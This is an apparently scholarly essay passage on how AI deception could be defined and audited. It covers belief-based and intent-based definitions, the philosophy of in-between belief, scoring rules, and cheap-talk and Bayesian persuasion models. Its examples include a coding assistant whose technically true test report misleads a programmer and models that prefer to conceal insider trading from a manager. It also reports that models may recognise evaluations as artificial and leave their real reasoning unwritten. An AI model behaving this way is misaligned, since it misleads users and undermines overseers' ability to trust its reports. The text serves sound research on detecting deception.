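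Suppose the programmer's credence that the module works is 0.5 and she would settle on 0.1 under semi-ideal conditions. A message that takes her to 0.95 is deceptive, because it increases the distance between her credence and the one she would settle on from 0.4 to 0.85. If she would have settled on 0.6, the same message would still be deceptive, because it moves her in the right direction but much too far. The literal definition may not help her much, because the test results are on her own computer and not available to humanity as a whole. An auditor would probably want to add whatever the assistant knew to the evidence, but that would change the definition.

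Because the definition doesn't assume that people deliberate well, it can also classify a true statement as deceptive. If someone would still think a vaccine was unsafe after studying all the evidence, a true statement that convinced her it was safe would count as deceptive, because it would move her away from the belief she would endorse. Tarsney accepts a standard of this kind because the alternative could lead to paternalism, where a system that aimed only to give people justified beliefs might hide evidence of side effects from those who would overreact to it.

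To apply the definition directly, researchers would have to measure what people believe before reading the system's output, what they believe afterwards, and what they endorse under semi-ideal conditions. If they used the same people for all three stages, the system's output might influence how those people later studied the evidence. If they used different people for each stage, they would have to assume that the groups were alike. They would also have to test many people on many questions. Tarsney estimates that evaluating one model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, and calls doing this at scale "not remotely realistic", since companies can cheaply produce new variants of each model. In practice, someone would have to predict the semi-ideal beliefs, which requires a model of what people would believe after reflection as well as how they first react.

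### Requiring truth instead

Instead of trying to control what readers believe, a developer could promise only that the system's statements are true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard of this kind. As Tarsney reports, it would have AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that current systems "should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false". An auditor applying the standard needs the facts and a view of what current systems can work out, but doesn't need to know the reader's credences. The standard would forbid an assistant that had seen the failing tests from writing "The module works", whoever was going to read it. It has some of the generality of a cryptographic guarantee, because it covers readers nobody thought to model.

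The standard would also permit true but misleading statements, such as "All the tests I ran passed" or Tarsney's example of a carmaker that boasts about a safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible organisation. Extending the standard to what a statement implies would require a model of a typical reader, as Cohen's definition does.

Evans and colleagues suggest that users could close this gap by asking the system questions, which they call truthfulness amplification. For example, a user could ask whether she would change her mind after a day of her own research, or whether an impartial auditor would find the last statement misleading. Tarsney replies that people reading an advertisement can't ask it anything, that a capable system might discourage the right questions or answer them misleadingly without stating a falsehood, and that some users won't think to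 ask.

To tell the programmer truthfully whether a day of research would change her mind, the assistant would also have to predict what she would conclude, which is close to predicting her semi-ideal belief. Truthfulness amplification therefore requires the assistant to have a model of humans, and an auditor would need one too to check its answers.

### Defining deception by the system's own beliefs and aims

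Thormann, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects that definitions based on effects confuse deception with error. Suppose a model has learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, when it doesn't. The model tells a user that it exists and links to a forum post, and she believes it. The answer takes her further from what she would endorse after seeing the evidence, so it is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, but it looks like an honest mistake. (Tarsney was defining deceptive statements rather than deceptive systems, as Thormann notes.)

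Thormann's alternative uses generalised beliefs and desires. These are internal states that together produce behaviour that tends to bring about what the system desires if its beliefs are true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either one can change the behaviour. A table has neither, but a thermostat has both in a very limited form, because it responds to the temperature it measures and the temperature someone has set. A system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to believe a falsehood, believes the opposite, and acts because it desires them to have the false belief and believes its action will produce it.

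The last condition requires the system to have its own model of the human. An auditor could try to read this user model, the assistant's internal representation of the programmer, instead of building a separate model of her. The definition still requires her to end up with a false belief, but Thormann drops this requirement for attempted deception. A guarantee against attempted deception would therefore concern only the system, and it would cover lies that the programmer saw through.

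The definition would not cover an assistant that had learned to write reassuring reports because users rated them highly, without representing what anyone would conclude from them. A programmer who believed such a report would still ship a broken module. Thormann argues that such a system is less dangerous because it can't adapt its behaviour to each person. That seems right for an AI system trying to escape its developers' control, but a phrase can mislead most programmers without being adapted to each of them.

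Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, also looks for the cause of an output. In a thought experiment, a program tosses one coin to decide whether it will trade on insider information and another to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade, but nothing in the program chooses concealment because of its effect on anyone. For Shkolnikov, deceit requires an intent to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective. The paper warns against four mistaken inferences:

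- from a later report of a choice to the conclusion that the model had already made it;
- from a false output to the conclusion that the model preferred it;
- from a preference for a falsehood to the conclusion that its misleading effect explains the preference;
- from deceptive behaviour to the conclusion that the deceptive strategy originated in the model.

One of Shkolnikov's experiments tested whether a recipient's knowledge affects a model's preference for concealment. Two models played Alpha, a trader that had received an illegal tip, and the prompt specified whether Alpha's manager, Amy, already knew about it. When Amy didn't know and no money depended on the answer, the preference for denying the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma 4 26B and 13 points higher for Qwen 3.6 27B than when she knew. This suggests that the models' answers depended partly on whether they could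 mislead her. The effect varied greatly with the question's framing, from 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen under positive framing to 8 and 1 under negative framing. Shkolnikov could not establish whether any deceptive objective came from the model itself rather than from its prompt or training.

Amy exists only in the prompt, so the experiment needed no information about real readers, but it also can't show what a real manager would have believed. Shkolnikov's definition of deceit also excludes some false reports that a real manager would receive. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give an answer that it ranks below the true one. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, when the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one response in five was false. These accidental falsehoods could mislead a reader as effectively as deceit.

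Working out what an AI system believes may be no easier than working out what its user believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes three obstacles, one of which is distinguishing a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines to go out and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. An experimenter can try to tell which it is by changing what the owner believes and seeing whether the dog behaves differently, roughly as Shkolnikov did with Amy.

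Role-play is another obstacle. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model told to play a trading bot, as in the insider-trading scenario on which Shkolnikov's experiments are based, is really trying to deceive anyone. They also showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, and asked who had probably written them. It often guessed an AI safety researcher, which suggests that it may have recognised the scenarios as artificial.

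Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about its identity, in which case it wasn't lying. An auditor who looks only for statements that a model knows to be false still has to establish what the model believes in that context. Models sometimes state an intention to deceive in their written reasoning, but they don't always write down the reasoning that produced their answers.

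Developers can rerun an assistant thousands of times with small changes to its instructions and examine its internal states, which they cannot do with the programmer. This could make a guarantee about the assistant's aims easier to support with evidence, but the guarantee would still not limit how wrong the programmer's beliefs end up.

### Requiring disclosure

A developer could also promise to disclose where a message came from. Park and colleagues support "bot-or-not" laws, which require AI systems and their outputs to be clearly distinguishable from humans and human-made content. Tarsney proposes further rules, which he calls "extreme transparency". Anyone publishing AI-generated content would have to identify the exact variant of the model and include the prompt and the model's full, unedited output. A QR code could link to all three.

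These can be read directly from digital data, so an auditor with the developer's records could check them without a model of human beliefs. Enforcement would still be difficult. Tarsney notes that a few sentences of text might be too short to hold a hidden watermark containing the whole prompt, and that keeping records looks more promising. Record-keeping works best when a few companies control the most capable models, and much less well once anyone can run a copy.

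Disclosing the prompt, the full output and the model's name would help a voter who received a political message and could see that a campaign had asked for it to be misleading. It would help the programmer less, because she wrote the prompt and has already read the misleading sentence that makes up the full output. The model's name would help if she knew its record, just as a reader who knew the rates Smyth and colleagues found would discount a clean report. If she took the name as a sign of quality, it could make her trust the report more.

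Tarsney doesn't expect disclosure to be enough on its own, so he also wants other AI systems, which he calls defensive systems, to add context to potentially misleading statements. Developers could train these systems on experiments with human participants, rewarding notes that lead readers to the conclusions people reach after sustained inquiry. They would have to repeat the experiments for each generation of AI systems. A defensive system trained this way would contain a model of humans learned from the participants, and any guarantee that relied on its notes would depend on that model being trustworthy.

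Developers could instead ask people to rate the notes for helpfulness, but the ratings would measure what the raters found helpful rather than what other readers came to believe. In either case, Tarsney assumes that people who see both sides of an argument will respond reasonably, "or at least not disastrously". This is a much weaker assumption than a prediction of each reader's credence, and it is too weak to guarantee that the programmer won't ship a broken module.

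## Whether people have beliefs definite enough to measure

Most definitions of deception depend on what the target believes after reading a message, and assume that there is a fact about this. Suppose the programmer reads "All the tests I ran passed" and sincerely tells her manager that the module works. Yet she won't use it for her own work, and she feels uneasy whenever a customer calls. The module is broken, so if she believes it works, her belief is false. But it isn't obvious whether she believes it, and learning more about her might not settle the question.

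### In-between belief

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that people are sometimes in a state of in-between belief, where it is not quite right to say either that they believe something or that they don't. One of his examples is gradual forgetting. As a student he lived across the hall from someone named Konstantin and knew his name well, but by the age of eighty he will not remember Konstantin at all. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describe the stages in between. After twenty years, a person might recall such a name with some effort or pick it out of a list. After forty, they might fail to correct someone who got it wrong, but still remember it when reminded of some vivid incident. It would be odd to say that the belief disappeared at a particular moment.

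People can also sincerely affirm something that their conduct contradicts. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white professor who has studied the evidence and argues with conviction that all races are equally intelligent. But black students never look bright to her on the first day of class. She is more surprised when they make a good comment than when other students do, and this affects her grading. She may know this about herself and want to change it.

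Schwitzgebel explains such cases by treating a belief as a cluster of dispositions, which are tendencies to do, feel or think certain things in certain circumstances. Someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, to look there when she wants one, to feel surprised if it is gone, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. People can have all, some or none of the dispositions associated with a belief. Those with all of them have the belief, those with none don't, and for the rest, it is more accurate to say that they believe it if they have more of the dispositions, especially the central ones. Some exceptions don't count against the belief. For example, a stingy man may never offer his beer to guests, but he still believes it is there.

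On this account, once we have described all of Juliet's dispositions, there is nothing further to discover about what she really believes. Her state of mind stays the same, but the best short description of it depends on why someone is asking. If we want to know which side she will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality. If one black student is advising another about whether to take her class, Schwitzgebel thinks it is fair to say that she doesn't.

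A credence doesn't capture these cases well either. Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Geraldine, sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana, but she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She is confident in some situations that he doesn't smoke it and in others that he does, so giving her a credence of 0.6 would wrongly suggest that she is mildly unsure.

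### Replies to Schwitzgebel

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, replies that credences can handle such cases, since an in-between believer may have a credence that depends heavily on context. Geraldine's might be close to 0 over lunch with a friend and close to 1 at two in the morning, when she has different evidence in front of her. He also doubts the example about forgetting. Even as a student, Schwitzgebel would have failed to recall his neighbour's name when blind drunk, so if a belief counted as in-between whenever the person would fail to recall it in some contexts, every belief would count.

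Schwitzgebel objects that a shifting credence doesn't tell us what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. She can also have both attitudes at once, as when she undervalues a black student's essay on intellectual equality while agreeing with its conclusion. These seem to be good objections to Rowbottom's view as a theory of belief, but a guarantee may not need a theory of belief. It could specify the moment that matters, such as when the programmer decides whether to ship, and limit her credence at that moment. The human model would then have to predict her credence in that situation, which might differ from what she tells her manager over lunch.

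Other philosophers reply that a belief is a representation stored in the mind, which a person may not always use. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other. They cite David Lewis, who believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. On this view, Juliet has an egalitarian belief, which she uses when she speaks and plans, and a racist one, which she uses in her quick reactions.

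Moore and Botterill think that Schwitzgebel groups together several different phenomena. In their view, the success of the hints shows that Konstantin's name is still in memory and only access to it has faded. A man who feels sure of a higher power in church but is swayed by the arguments against one in debates has contradictory beliefs. Juliet consciously believes in equality, but this belief conflicts with information she can't consciously reach. They compare her case with blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field but can still walk around objects there.

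If these philosophers are right, the programmer either has or hasn't stored the belief that the module works, but the auditor might still not get a clear verdict. If the programmer has stored both "it works" and "it is broken", she has the false belief that the traditional definition of deception requires, but she also has the true one and could act on either. If her unease comes from something other than a belief, she has only the false belief, even though she refuses to use the module herself. She could behave the same way in both cases, so the auditor would need a theory of how people store information as well as a record of what she said and did.

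### Three ways to repair a definition of deception

Suppose Schwitzgebel is right that it is indeterminate whether the programmer believes that the module works. The assistant has deceived her only if she holds a false belief, so it is also indeterminate whether the assistant deceived her. More evidence can't settle this, because we could know all her dispositions and still have no yes-or-no answer. If a developer has guaranteed that the assistant deceives nobody, it is then indeterminate whether the guarantee has been kept.

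One possible fix is to treat deception as a matter of degree. An auditor could list ten dispositions that go with believing the module works, such as saying so, shipping it and not checking it again, and count how many the report produced. But Rowbottom asks how anyone could measure a proportion of the dispositions without a complete list, and Schwitzgebel thinks such lists go on indefinitely. Schwitzgebel also thinks no firm rule separates exceptions that count against a belief from those that can be excused. The programmer's refusal to use the module might reflect doubt, or she might just prefer her old tools. The auditor would have to decide what goes on the list, how much each item counts and which exceptions to excuse.

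A single score also hides important differences. One programmer might voice doubts about a broken module but ship it anyway, while another says that it works but holds it back. Both could score 5 out of 10, although only the first has given customers broken software. A guarantee that every score stays below 6 would allow both outcomes.

Alternatively, the auditor could give a verdict only in clear cases, where the target has nearly all of the dispositions or nearly none. Most people may be clear cases, since Schwitzgebel says that those who have some of the dispositions for a belief usually have the rest. But the developer must still decide what to promise about everyone else. If the guarantee rules out only clear deception, an assistant that leaves its users half convinced will pass, even if they are convinced enough to ship. If it requires that users are clearly not deceived, it will rule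 out many reports that leave only a little false confidence. The auditor would also have to decide where clear cases end, since that line is vague.

The definition could also specify actions instead of beliefs. The developer would guarantee that the assistant's reports don't lead people to ship broken modules. Shipping usually leaves a record, so this brings the guarantee closer to bit-level observables. The auditor still has to work out what the programmer would have done without the report. This is probably the best option when a few known actions account for most of the harm.

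The guarantee is then no longer about deception, however, because people's actions depend on what they want as well as on what they believe. Schwitzgebel takes an example from Roderick Chisholm, in which a man believes that his aunt will arrive at the railway terminal in twenty-five minutes. He will go to meet her only if he wants to and has a reasonable idea of how to get there. Similarly, the programmer with a deadline may ship regardless of what she believes, and one who is completely convinced by the report may still not ship if her company has cancelled the project. The guarantee would also miss any harmful action that nobody thought to list, such as a programmer recommending the assistant to a colleague because of its false report.

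### Paying people to state their credences

People often do seem to have a fairly definite credence, and researchers need a way to find out what it is. If they simply ask, people may answer carelessly or say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Economists therefore often pay for accuracy using a scoring rule, which sets the payment by comparing the stated credence with what turns out to be true. A scoring rule is proper if people do best by stating their true credence.

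Suppose the programmer's credence that the module works is *p*, and she reports *q*. Under a quadratic scoring rule, she receives 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the module works and 1 − *q*² if it is broken. Her expected payment is

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] + (1 − *p*) × [1 − *q*²]

Multiplying this out gives 1 − *p* + 2*pq* − *q*², which is the same as

1 − *p* + *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

Only the last term depends on what she reports. It is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers her expected payment otherwise, so she does best by reporting her true credence. If her credence is 0.8, her expected payment is 0.84 for reporting 0.8, 0.83 for reporting 0.7 and 0.80 for reporting 0.6.

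This derivation assumes that she cares only about her average payment. As *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out, on a scale where the maximum is 100, a report of 0.5 pays 75 whatever happens, which may appeal to someone who dislikes risk. For example, a person with a credence of 0.8 who values money in proportion to its square root would do better by reporting 0.7 than 0.8. Economists designed the binarized scoring rule to avoid this problem. It uses the same formulas to set the person's chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than the size of a payment. Since the only outcomes are winning and not winning, a person who wants the best chance of winning should report truthfully whatever their attitude to risk.

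Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report their beliefs truthfully when they are rewarded for accuracy. They told students the probability that a random draw had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked how likely it was that the urn was red, so the right answer was the number the students had just read. Everyone also read that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning the $8 prize. In a group that saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in a group that didn't see them. When the true probability wasn't 0.5, the figures were 52.8% and 20.3%. Only 15% of the students who saw the chances reported truthfully every time, compared with 50% of those who didn't.

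In the group that saw the chances, more than half of the false reports on these uneven probabilities fell between the true number and 0.5. When the true probability of red is 0.8, reporting 0.7 lowers the overall chance of winning by only 1 percentage point. The lower report cuts the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Some students may have wanted the better chance if the urn was blue, and others may have had trouble combining the two chances. Giving students a calculator that combined them reduced false reports on uneven probabilities to 39.8%, so confusion seems to be part of the explanation.

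A pull towards 0.5 would make misled people look less misled than they are. If an assistant's report raised the programmer's credence in a falsehood to 0.95 and she reported 0.8, an auditor would underestimate the harm. The bias can also hide differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of gender and competition and found that men were more overconfident than women when participants didn't see the exact incentives, but not when they did.

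Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, later reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. Researchers still have reason to pay for accuracy, since the 2022 paper cites several studies in which paying worked better than not paying. Telling people that honesty pays without showing them the figures seems to work better than showing the figures. But about a fifth of the reports were still false when the figures were withheld, and the researchers could count them only because they had supplied the true probability. An auditor who asks the programmer about the module has no such number to compare with her answer.

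Paying people for accurate answers can also change what they do. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) examines this problem for questions tied to a person's own choices. If a researcher pays the programmer for accurately predicting how many customers will complain about the module, the programmer can earn the full amount by holding the module back and predicting zero.

All these calculations assume that *p* exists. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that classical scoring rules are designed for people whose belief is a single probability distribution. Geraldine could still type a number into the form, but the number would depend on whether she was defending her son or watching him come home.

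### Why choices alone do not fix credences

Another problem arises when a prize is worth more to someone in one state of the world than in another. Suppose the programmer will lose her job if the module is broken, which would make an extra dollar worth three times as much to her. An auditor offers her a choice between $30 if the module works and $30 if it is broken, and she is indifferent. The auditor can explain her indifference in two ways. If a dollar is always worth the same to her, her credence that the module works must be 0.5. If the auditor allows for the job, her credence satisfies *p* × 1 = (1 − *p*) × 3, so it is 0.75.

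Offering her more bets wouldn't help. The appeal of each bet depends on her credence in each state multiplied by the value of the prize in that state, so the auditor can always assume a higher credence and a correspondingly lower value, or the reverse, without changing which bets she would choose. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made this point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) using two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state of the world. The same choices imply one set of probabilities if dollars are assumed to have the same value in every state, and another if yen are.

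Scoring rules don't avoid the problem, even when they reward reports with chances of winning a prize. If the programmer has a credence of 0.75 that the module works, but the prize would be worth three times as much to her if it were broken, she does best by reporting 0.5. If the module is in fact broken, her report would appear to satisfy a guarantee limiting credence in a falsehood to 0.6, even though her actual credence is well over that limit.

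The auditor could instead test people who have nothing at stake in the module, but they may read the report less carefully than someone whose job depends on it. Asking the programmer how much money would matter to her in each case could also help, but the auditor would then be relying on what she says rather than on what she chooses. (Developers who infer people's values from their feedback have the reverse problem, because feedback depends on beliefs too.)

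### How asking can change a belief

A question can also create the belief the researcher wanted to record. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish beliefs a person has already stored from beliefs the person infers when asked. Someone who knows that there are eight planets may never have considered whether there are fewer than 127, but will readily agree when asked. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum predict that people will take longer to make this judgement than to judge that there are eight, because inference takes time.

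The programmer may likewise never have considered whether the assistant ran all 40 tests. If an auditor asks her how likely this is, she may reread "All the tests I ran passed", notice the wording and answer 0.3. Before the question, she may have had only a vague sense that everything was fine, and that might have been enough for her to ship the module.

A large payment for accuracy could make this worse. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* warns that a proper rule may pay an analyst too little to make costly research worthwhile. An auditor who wants to know what the report led the programmer to believe would worry instead about paying too much, because the programmer would then have a reason to run the tests before answering.

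Researchers who study how AI messages change beliefs can check for part of this effect by questioning only a random half of their participants. If fewer of the questioned programmers ship the module, the questions probably changed their beliefs. If both halves ship at the same rate, the questions may still have changed beliefs that didn't affect that decision, and the researchers can't find out what the unquestioned half believed without asking them.

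## The ideal Bayesian listener of economic theory

An auditor who can't measure a reader's credence could try to predict it from a theory of how people respond to messages. Economists have built such theories around games in which a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. The standard receiver in these games is Bayesian, which means she updates her credences by Bayes' rule, and she has a correct model of how the sender chooses messages. By one natural test of deception, no assistant could deceive her.

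### Cheap talk

Economists call communication "cheap talk" when messages cost nothing to send and the sender can say anything regardless of the facts. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much a Bayesian receiver can learn from cheap talk when the sender's interests differ from the receiver's.

Suppose an official knows what share of a harvest has failed, and a donor considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The donor wants to cover exactly the share lost, while the official wants her to cover 0.1 more. If she believed any figure he gave, he would always add 0.1 to the true share. She knows this, so she can't simply believe a precise figure.

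A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the official says "light" when the loss is below 0.3 and "severe" when it is above. The donor responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. An official whose loss is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. He prefers "light" for smaller losses and "severe" for larger ones. Neither side has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium of such games, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reports only the range.

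With less conflict, the official could use more and narrower ranges. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extremes. If both parties want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything in equilibrium. If their interests are exactly opposed, both do as well as they would in a "babbling" equilibrium, where the receiver ignores the messages because they carry no information.

The donor gains from listening. If she ignored the official and always covered 0.5, her average squared error would be about 0.083. Listening to him say "light" or "severe" reduces it to about 0.031. But sometimes his report leads her to a worse decision than the other word would have. If the loss is 0.35, the official says "severe" and she covers 0.65, which is further from the truth than the 0.15 she would have covered after "light". She knows this happens whenever the loss is between 0.3 and 0.4, but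 she can't tell when it is happening.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In cheap talk, the sender chooses a message after learning the facts. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses beforehand what information to produce, and the receiver sees both that choice and the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers the two possible mistakes equally bad. She therefore convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants.)

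The prosecutor and the judge both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result of his investigation, but he decides what to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses. Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants.

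The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. His best choice is one that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. When the judge sees "guilty", her posterior is

P(guilty | "guilty") = (1 × 0.3) ÷ (1 × 0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for her to convict. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones, so she convicts 60. It returns "innocent" for the other 40, and she acquits them, certain that they are innocent.

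The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. She also knows that half the people she convicts are innocent. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as he would under full disclosure, but the judge's verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

### Why a Bayesian receiver is not misled on average

The judge's posterior is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in 40%, so its average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her prior. Her average posterior equals her prior for any investigation. The average is found by multiplying the chance of each possible result by the chance of guilt given that result, then adding up the products. Each product is the chance that the defendant is guilty and that result occurs, so the products add up to the overall chance of guilt, which is her prior.

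On average, the prosecutor's investigation moves her towards the truth whether the defendant is innocent or guilty, so it does not tend to mislead her about innocent defendants. If the defendant is innocent, her credence in guilt rises to 0.5 with probability 3/7 and falls to 0 with probability 4/7, which averages about 0.21, down from 0.3. If the defendant is guilty, it always rises to 0.5.

No sender can do otherwise to a Bayesian receiver. Let *p* be her prior in some proposition and *q* her posterior. Cases with a high *q* make up a larger share of those in which the proposition is true, in proportion to *q* ÷ *p*. Her average posterior when it is true is therefore

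average of *q*² over all cases ÷ *p*

The average of the squares of a set of numbers is never less than the square of their average. Since the average of *q* is *p*, the average of *q*² is at least *p*², and the result is at least *p*² ÷ *p*, or *p*. So, on average, her credence in a true proposition never falls, even if the sender lies whenever he can.

A developer could exploit this result. Suppose a guarantee requires that an assistant's messages do not, on average, raise users' credence in falsehoods. If the human model is a Bayesian receiver with an accurate prior, every assistant satisfies the guarantee, including one that always writes "All tests passed". The Bayesian receiver would know that this assistant always writes the same thing and would ignore the message.

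If the judge takes the report as honest, she sees the same "guilty" results, but her posterior is 1 instead of 0.5. Her average credence in guilt is then 0.6, twice the true rate. For innocent defendants it averages 3/7, or about 0.43, so the investigation moves her away from the truth. But she convicts the same 60 people as the Bayesian judge, so an auditor who looked only at reports and verdicts couldn't tell the two judges apart.

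A Bayesian judge and a trusting judge would reach different verdicts if the prosecutor changed his methods. If he always reported "guilty", the Bayesian judge would still put the probability of guilt at 0.3 and acquit everyone, while the trusting judge would convict everyone. Their verdicts would also differ if the prosecutor kept the original investigation but the standard of proof rose to 0.9, because the Bayesian judge would then convict nobody and the trusting judge would still convict 60.

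### Deceiving a rational listener

Some economists define a false belief as one that doesn't follow from the receiver's prior and the sender's actual strategy, and conclude that deception can't happen in equilibrium. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) rejects this definition and considers one case at a time.

In Sobel's definition, a message is a lie if it has an accepted meaning and that meaning excludes the truth as the sender believes it to be. Working this out requires a common language but no model of the audience. Deception does require one. A message is deceptive if some other message the sender could have sent would have left the receiver with more accurate beliefs, in the following sense:

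beliefs after the message = *k* × beliefs after the alternative + (1 − *k*) × beliefs that rule out the truth

Here *k* is at least 0 and less than 1, and the alternative must leave the truth possible. Suppose the prosecutor can choose his words and says "guilty" of an innocent man. The judge then believes the man is guilty with probability 0.5, but she would have put it at 0 if the prosecutor had said "innocent". Her beliefs are an equal mixture of the accurate ones and certainty that the man is guilty, so the prosecutor has deceived her, with *k* = 0.5. Sobel analyses a cheap-talk game with this pattern of messages and reaches the same conclusion. In some cases, the receiver is deceived despite reasoning perfectly.

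Lying and deception can also occur separately. If every referee exaggerates and every employer discounts the praise by the right amount, the letters contain lies but deceive nobody. A receiver who ignores a message can't be deceived by it either. Sobel compares a message with the other messages the sender could have sent, rather than with the receiver's prior, so a partial disclosure can be deceptive even if it improves the receiver's beliefs, as long as the sender could have disclosed everything. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure, which starts from what the listener would have done on her prior, could classify the same disclosure as not deceptive.

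Sobel also defines damage. A message damages the receiver if another message would have led her to a better decision. The official who says "severe" about a loss of 0.35 damages the donor, since she would have come closer to covering the loss if he had said "light". But he doesn't deceive her, because "light" would have convinced her that a loss of 0.35 was impossible. So even with a perfect model of the donor, an auditor would flag this message when testing outcomes but not when testing beliefs. Sobel notes that a receiver may still prefer a sender who sometimes damages her to one she has to ignore.

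In these definitions, the receiver's beliefs are the ones the sender expects her to form. If an assistant wrongly expected users to discount its claims, it could mislead them without deceiving them in Sobel's sense. Sobel accepts that intending to deceive and succeeding are likely to diverge when the parties' beliefs differ.

### How people listen in experiments

Real senders and receivers don't behave quite like those in the theory. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) had people play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game in the laboratory. Senders' messages revealed more about the truth than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they should have in that equilibrium. Average payoffs were still very close to the theory's predictions. Trusting receivers did reasonably well because their senders were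 more honest than predicted. They might do much worse against a sender who had learned how trusting they were.

One explanation is that people reason only a few steps ahead. In a level-*k* model, the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe them, while people at each higher level respond to those below. A level-0 official reports the true loss. A level-1 official expects to be believed, so he adds 0.1. A level-1 donor expects this and subtracts 0.1, and a level-2 official expects her to do so and adds 0.2. The exaggerated figures still rise with the true loss, so a donor can learn more from them than from "light" and "severe".

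The donor's error depends on both people's levels. If the true loss is 0.5, a level-2 official reports 0.7, and a level-0 donor covers 0.7 while a level-1 donor covers 0.6. If an honest official reports 0.5, the level-1 donor covers only 0.4. As with Trofim on the train from Moscow, an auditor can't work out which reports mislead the donor without knowing how many steps ahead the donor reasons.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among people in Taiwan and classified them into level-*k* types. The sender knew which of five possible states was true and had reason to exaggerate it to a receiver, who wanted to match the true state. The same people played a simpler version with three states, and their behaviour came closer to equilibrium. If simplifying a game changes how well people reason about it, a person's level in the laboratory may not predict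 how she reads a long technical report.

People also have trouble interpreting silence. In a disclosure game, the sender can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the sender has a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and wants the receiver to guess as high as possible. A sender with a 5 will reveal it. The receiver then takes silence to mean a number from 1 to 4, which averages 2.5, so a sender with a 4 does better to reveal it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2. In equilibrium, only a sender with a 1 might stay silent, so a Bayesian receiver who is told nothing guesses 1.

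In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested a game of this kind. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence. Senders mostly anticipated this, and those who expected receivers to guess higher after silence withheld more.

A "cursed" receiver makes this mistake. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin (2005) introduced the term for people who don't fully take into account how others' actions depend on what those others know. A half-cursed receiver's posterior is halfway between her prior and the Bayesian posterior. Suppose senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. The right guess is 1.5, but a half-cursed receiver guesses 2.25, halfway between 1.5 and the overall average of 3. A sender with a 2 therefore gains by staying silent, which he wouldn't if she guessed 1.5.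 A sender with a 3 still does better to reveal it.

### Being right on average and wrong when it matters

*A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) explains deception by assuming that people have correct beliefs about how others behave on average across a group of situations, but don't distinguish between the situations. People update on these averages by Bayes' rule. An earlier version of the paper defines deception as choosing actions to induce mistaken inferences and take advantage of them.

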